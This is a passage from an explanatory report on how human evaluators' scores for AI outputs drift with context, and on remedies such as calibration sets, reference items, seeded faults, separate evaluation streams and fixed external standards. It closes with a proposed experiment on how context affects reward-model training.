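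Practice items that range from the worst outputs to the best give all evaluators the same idea of the range. Discarding the practice scores also removes the cautious scores that people tend to give at the start of a series. The English teachers who rated stories in Karpinska and colleagues' study needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Twenty practice items before 100 real ones would take a sixth of an evaluator's time.

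Practice can fail in several ways. Its effect may wear off, since Scholer and colleagues' search assessors seemed to recalibrate as they saw more documents. If the practice items come with correct answers, evaluators may learn from the share of faulty ones to flag too readily or too reluctantly. And if the practice items span a much wider range of quality than the real outputs, evaluators may give nearly all the real outputs similar scores.

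Evaluators may also need practice using the scale. Knowles and Lo found that some translation annotators clustered their scores around the tick marks on the slider, and that the clusters moved when the organizers changed the number of ticks. Other annotators used the whole slider. The instructions didn't say which to do, so both approaches were reasonable. Knowles and Lo suggest clearer instructions, sample translations with the expected range of scores, or pairs of translations with an explanation of why their scores should differ.

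### Why standardizing each batch can erase real differences

Some evaluators are lenient and others strict, so teams often standardize scores before combining them. The usual method turns each score $x$ into a *z-score*:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of a group of scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. After this step, every group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

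The organizers of the translation evaluations sometimes standardized scores within each batch of 100 to 200 sentences. Suppose an evaluator gives one translation in each of two batches a 65 out of 100. In a batch with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, the 65 becomes −1.5. In a batch with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, it becomes +1.0. If the evaluator was equally strict both times, the two translations are equally good, and the first batch has a higher mean because its translations were better overall. Standardizing removes that difference between the batches, so the translation in the first batch wrongly appears worse than the one in the second.

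A team that standardized each week's chatbot scores this way would lose its measure of progress. If the average score rose from 50 to 80 over two months, the average z-score would still be 0 every week.

Standardizing scores by batch can change the order of an annotator's own scores, which an adjustment for that person's strictness should never do. Knowles and Lo compared annotators' raw scores with their batch-standardized ones and found that the rank correlation was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76 in extreme cases.

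Standardizing all of an evaluator's scores together keeps them in the same order. But if one evaluator receives better outputs than another, the method will treat some of the difference in quality as leniency.

### A set that everyone rates

Knowles and Lo's remedy is a *calibration set*, a fixed group of items that every evaluator rates. In 2022, the organizers used one for each of six language pairs. All annotators working on a pair scored the same sentences, up to 100 of them, in the same order and with the same surrounding text. A team can calculate each evaluator's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from these scores alone. If an evaluator averages 70 on the set with a standard deviation of 12, a 65 from that evaluator becomes −0.42 in every later batch. Because everyone rates the same translations, differences between evaluators' averages on the set come from the evaluators.

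Calibration takes up a smaller share of an annotator's work when they go on to score more segments. With a calibration set of 100 segments, that share was about 3% for the median English–Chinese annotator, who scored 3,600 more, and 11% for the median English–Japanese annotator, who scored 800 more. It was a third for annotators who scored the minimum of 200 more.

Knowles and Lo recommend deliberately choosing items that cover the range of quality evaluators are likely to see, from weak systems' output to human translations. A set with only very good and very bad items would show little about how an evaluator scores items of middling quality.

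Some differences between evaluators remain after this correction. One annotator gave all 100 calibration segments a score between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. On some screens, one point is about six pixels of slider movement. Standardizing turns a one-point difference between this person's scores into 1.3 standard deviations, as much as a 26-point difference from someone whose standard deviation is 20.

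Evaluators can also disagree about which translations are better. The median rank correlation between two English–Japanese annotators was only 0.25, and rescaling their scores can't raise it. A team could use the calibration set to select evaluators who agree, but Knowles and Lo warn that this may remove legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects.

The method assumes that people keep using the scale as they did on the calibration set. Knowles and Lo found by visual inspection that annotators' ranges and patterns of scoring stayed fairly consistent in later batches. They leave open whether people shift their scores when batch quality changes, which is the case that matters most for a model in training.

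### Meta's calibration across languages

Meta wanted to compare translation quality across languages, but an evaluator who can judge Zulu usually can't judge Hindi, so the evaluators couldn't all rate the same translations. Because they all knew English, Licht, Gao and colleagues, in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, had them compare pairs of English sentences, one from a machine and one from a human translator, and rate from 1 to 5 how closely the meanings matched. The calibration set had 1,000 pairs, 200 at each score level, on which earlier evaluators had agreed. It was nearly as large as the set of 1,012 sentence pairs that evaluators judged for each direction of translation.

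The correction shifts all scores for a language by the same amount. If the agreed average is 3.0 and one language's evaluators average 3.2, the team subtracts 0.2 from each of that language's scores. The table shows the correction's effect on some of the 14 languages translated into English.

| Language | Score and rank before | Score and rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 (1st) | 4.64 (3rd) |
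| Bosnian | 4.75 (3rd) | 4.73 (1st) |
| Portuguese | 4.61 (5th) | 4.65 (2nd) |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 (10th) | 4.19 (7th) |

The rise of Portuguese is plausible, since the language is fairly close to English and Meta had plenty of training data for it. Across all languages and both directions, the correction raised the correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality from 0.797 to 0.854. That measure is mainly based on overlap with a human translation, so the higher correlation is only modest evidence of accuracy. A more elaborate correction, which also assumed that human translations were equally good in every language, gave a correlation of only 0.839.

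Licht and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two English sentences differs from judging a translation against its source. Someone could be strict at one and lenient at the other. They found that shifts of more than 0.5 tended to overcorrect, and that limiting the largest shifts improved the match with automatic measures.

A shift can also push scores off the scale. A system with a score of 4.8 and a correction of +0.3 would get 5.1 out of 5. For upward corrections, Licht and colleagues propose

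$$f(x) = x + \tanh(5-x)\,\tanh(\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the original correction. The function $\tanh$ leaves small numbers almost unchanged and never exceeds 1, so the correction shrinks as a score approaches 5. The 4.8 becomes 4.86.

### Correcting with two reference items

To check whether evaluators become stricter over time, a team can insert *reference items*, fixed outputs of known quality, into every batch. A calibration set that they rate only once can't show this change. With two reference items, the team can correct for both a shift in the ratings and a stretch in the scale.

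Suppose the reference items average 2.0 and 4.0 in the first batch and 1.4 and 4.2 in the second. Their gap has grown from 2.0 points to 2.8, so each point in the second batch is worth $2.0/2.8 \approx 0.71$ points in the first. A new output that scores 3.0 in the second batch is 1.6 points above the lower reference item, so on the first batch's scale it scores

$$2.0 + \frac{2.0}{2.8}\,(3.0-1.4) \approx 3.14$$

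The correction estimates the score evaluators would have given the output in the first batch. They may have been too harsh or too kind then as well, so 3.14 is not necessarily the right score.

Random variation can easily be larger than such a small change. If each of the four reference averages comes from 25 independent ratings with a standard deviation of one point, the corrected score has a standard error of about 0.18, which is larger than its change of 0.14. With 400 ratings per average, the standard error falls to 0.04.

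Corrected scores are less reliable outside the range of the two reference items. The same formula turns a 5 in the second batch into 4.57, so no output in that batch can reach 5 after correction. That may be right if evaluators have become more generous at the top of the scale, but neither reference item provides evidence of this.

The formula also fails when context distorts the middle of the scale, as it did for Zieliński's listeners. If the reference items are the best and worst outputs, their scores may not change at all, and the formula would correct none of the error. Adding a few reference items from the middle of the range would reveal the distortion.

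Reference items also change the context they are meant to measure. Suppose a batch has clips with quality levels of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. Range-frequency theory, with range and rank weighted equally, predicts that the worst gets a 1 and the best gets a 5. If the team adds reference clips at 10 and 90, the same two clips get 1.8 and 3.7, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1.8. With reference clips at 25 and 55, the gap would be 2.7 points. Milder reference items preserve more of the differences between real outputs, but they leave more scores outside the range they can check. Using the same reference items in every batch makes the contexts more alike, which is why MUSHRA listening tests include them.

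Reference items may not reveal a change in a trainer's *message* at all. Suppose Ana gives her driver lower scores because she expects it to keep improving. She may still give a reference clip of a different driver the same score as before, since she isn't trying to teach that one.

### Old pairs in new batches

Repeating items also works for comparisons. When evaluators' choices become less decisive, as they did at Anthropic and Meta, repeating old pairs can show whether the outputs have become more alike or the evaluators have become worse at telling them apart.

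Suppose the better answers won 74% of the votes in early pairs but win only 67% in new pairs. If evaluators judge the early pairs again and the better answers still win 74%, the new answers are probably closer in quality. If the better answers in the early pairs now also win only 67%, the evaluators have probably become less sensitive to differences in quality. About 660 votes in each period would give an 80% chance of finding a drop of that size statistically significant.

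Showing evaluators old pairs again uses votes that could have gone to new outputs. Evaluators may also remember their first choice and repeat it to be consistent, so a team should leave a long gap or ask different people from the same pool. If the old pairs now appear among better answers, both answers in a pair may look poor, which could change the criteria people use to choose between them.

### Known faults

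A team that inserts known faults into a queue can measure how many faults its evaluators miss. For example, an evaluator with a sensitivity of 2 might review 1,000 real answers, 20 of them faulty, and 100 seeded faults that are equally hard to spot. The seeded faults raise the share of faults in the queue from 2% to 11%. If the evaluator adopts the best criterion for that share, they will catch about 48 of the seeded faults and 10 of the real ones, and wrongly flag about 20 good answers. A second reviewer can check the 30 flags on real answers and confirm 10. Dividing 10 by the catch rate of 0.48 gives an estimate of 21 real faults, close to the true 20.

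Without the seeds, the same evaluator would have caught about 3 of the 20 real faults. With them, the evaluator catches 10, but has to review 100 extra items and raises about 20 false alarms. Seeding might not raise the catch rate if the evaluator doesn't notice that faults have become more common, but the seeds would still provide a way to measure it.

The estimate is too low if the seeded faults are easier to spot than real ones. If the evaluator caught 90 of 100 obvious seeds and still caught 10 of the real faults, the team would estimate 11 real faults, about half the true number. Realistic seeds are hard to make. Translation annotators scored most of the deliberately damaged sentences near 0, well below the scores of ordinary bad translations.

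Seeded faults can also affect the scores of the items around them. Annotators scored repeated, undamaged sentences 1.9 points lower out of 100, on average, when they followed damaged ones, and about the same when they came before any damage. Knowles and Lo recommend leaving these repeated sentences out of the systems' totals. Otherwise, a system would lose points just because the organizers used its translations for quality control. For a chatbot, a team could keep each seeded fault in its own conversation and exclude those conversations from training and from average scores.

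### Separate streams for separate purposes

No single mix of outputs shown to evaluators suits every purpose. Training benefits from outputs close to what the current model produces, which become more alike as the model improves. Keeping scores stable requires a range of quality that stays the same from month to month. Finding faults requires enough faulty outputs to keep evaluators alert and to measure what they miss, even when the model rarely makes mistakes.

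The evidence suggests dividing the work into separate streams that share some reference items. This is an inference from separate findings, and none of the experiments tested this arrangement.

| Stream | What evaluators see | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Mostly fresh pairs from the current model, plus some outside answers | Which answer is better |
| Tracking | Current answers in balanced blocks with older ones that cover a fixed range | A score |
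| Fault-finding | A random sample of current answers, with seeded faults | Pass or fail |

The streams could share about 20 reference answers, which evaluators would compare, score, or pass or fail as they do the other answers in their stream. If the fault-finding evaluators began to fail a reference answer they used to pass, the team would know that the evaluators' standard had changed, because the answer would be the same as before.

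The reference answers would appear alongside different answers in each stream, so an average one might look excellent among answers with seeded faults but weak among the current model's best work. The reference answers are therefore better for detecting changes within a stream than for converting scores between streams.

Ideally, different people would work on each stream. In Radbruch and Schiprowski's interviews, a night's break removed nearly all of the previous candidate's influence, so a small team could give evaluators different streams on different days. But in Wolfe's study, the effects of feedback on people's readiness to report skin cancer lasted more than a night, so anyone who learns which seeded faults they missed should probably stay in the fault-finding stream.

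Separate streams leave fewer judgments for training. A team that can collect 1,000 judgments a week might use 700 for training, 200 for tracking and 100 for finding faults. If having 30% fewer training labels would make the model worse than undetected drift would, the team should make the other two streams smaller or run them less often.

### A standard from outside the queue

Scores are easier to compare over time if evaluators judge outputs against a fixed standard rather than against other outputs. The research group Epoch AI does this by testing models on tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand, using the standard it applies to its staff.

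Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt per task, without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on which Epoch would evaluate an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over, but 65% still counts as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person.

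In November 2026, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which led Epoch's index of benchmark results. If Epoch had graded the models only against each other, the best could have looked excellent.

Even with a fixed standard, graders may become stricter about what counts as a clear chart after seeing many good ones, just as the professionals in Shankar and colleagues' study changed their criteria. The tasks can change too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. If a model scores 100% on one of 11 tasks and 60% on the rest, dropping the easy one lowers its average from 64% to 60%, although the model is no worse. To compare scores over time, a team would have to keep solved tasks in the average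 or recalculate the old scores without them.

This kind of grading also takes far more work than most benchmarks, so it is better suited to occasional checks on the tracking stream than to the thousands of judgments needed to train a reward model.

### An experiment on context and training

Context clearly shifts people's scores in many settings, and training experiments show that the choice of outputs affects what a model learns. No study covered here has connected these findings by changing only what evaluators see alongside the same outputs and then training a reward model on each set of labels. The following experiment would do that.

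Researchers would collect 5,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. Half would come from an early version of a model and half from a later, better one. In 1,000 of the pairs, one answer would be more fluent and the other more accurate, because evaluators' choices between such answers should be the easiest to shift.

**Context.** The answers around the targets would be 80% poor and 20% good for some evaluators, half and half for others, and 20% poor and 80% good for the rest. The best and worst answers would be the same in all three mixes, so only the proportions would differ.

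**Judgments.** For each mix, one group would choose between the two answers in each pair, and another would score the same answers one at a time, with the two answers to a prompt far apart in the queue. Each of the six groups would have 100 randomly assigned people. Each person would judge 30 context pairs first, then 50 target pairs mixed with another 50 context pairs. At two minutes per pair, this would take a little over four hours per person and 2,600 hours in total. In an additional group, each person would judge a single item, providing the baseline without context that Kravitz and Balzer found missing from most earlier studies.

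The researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's labels for the target answers, starting from the same language model and repeating each run several times to measure chance variation. They would then test the reward models on new pairs of answers, including some that software can check, such as code, and some that experts had judged slowly against a written standard.

Researchers could also use the existing labels to simulate a model that improves during labeling, by combining labels for early answers from the mostly poor context with labels for later answers from the mostly good context. If scores show contrast, meaning that an answer scores lower when seen among better ones, a reward model trained on the combined scores should underrate the later answers. A reward model trained on the combined choices should avoid that error if context shifts the ratings of both answers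 in a pair by the same amount.

With 5,000 choices per group, the experiment could detect a change of about three percentage points in how often people choose a given type of answer, or about six points among the 1,000 fluent-or-accurate pairs. Differences between evaluators would make it somewhat less sensitive.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Scores shift with the mix, but choices don't | Teams that train on choices can select outputs for their training value alone. They need calibration mainly to track progress. |
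| Choices shift, mostly between fluent and accurate answers | Context changes how much each quality counts. The mix in the queue partly determines what the model learns, even with comparisons. |
| Choices become less consistent but favor the same answers | Context changes how well people tell answers apart. More labels per pair would compensate. |
| Labels shift, but all the reward models do equally well on the new pairs | Training averages out the shifts. Context is a problem for progress reports more than for training. |
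| Neither scores nor choices shift | Full-length answers may resist context effects, or the three mixes may have seemed too similar. Evaluators' ratings of the context answers would help show which. |

If the reward models differ, the tests on new pairs would show which mix of answers produces the most accurate labels. If mostly good answers work best, an improving model will supply that mix on its own. If mostly poor answers or an even mix works best, teams would have a reason to keep showing evaluators poor answers, even when those answers teach the model little.
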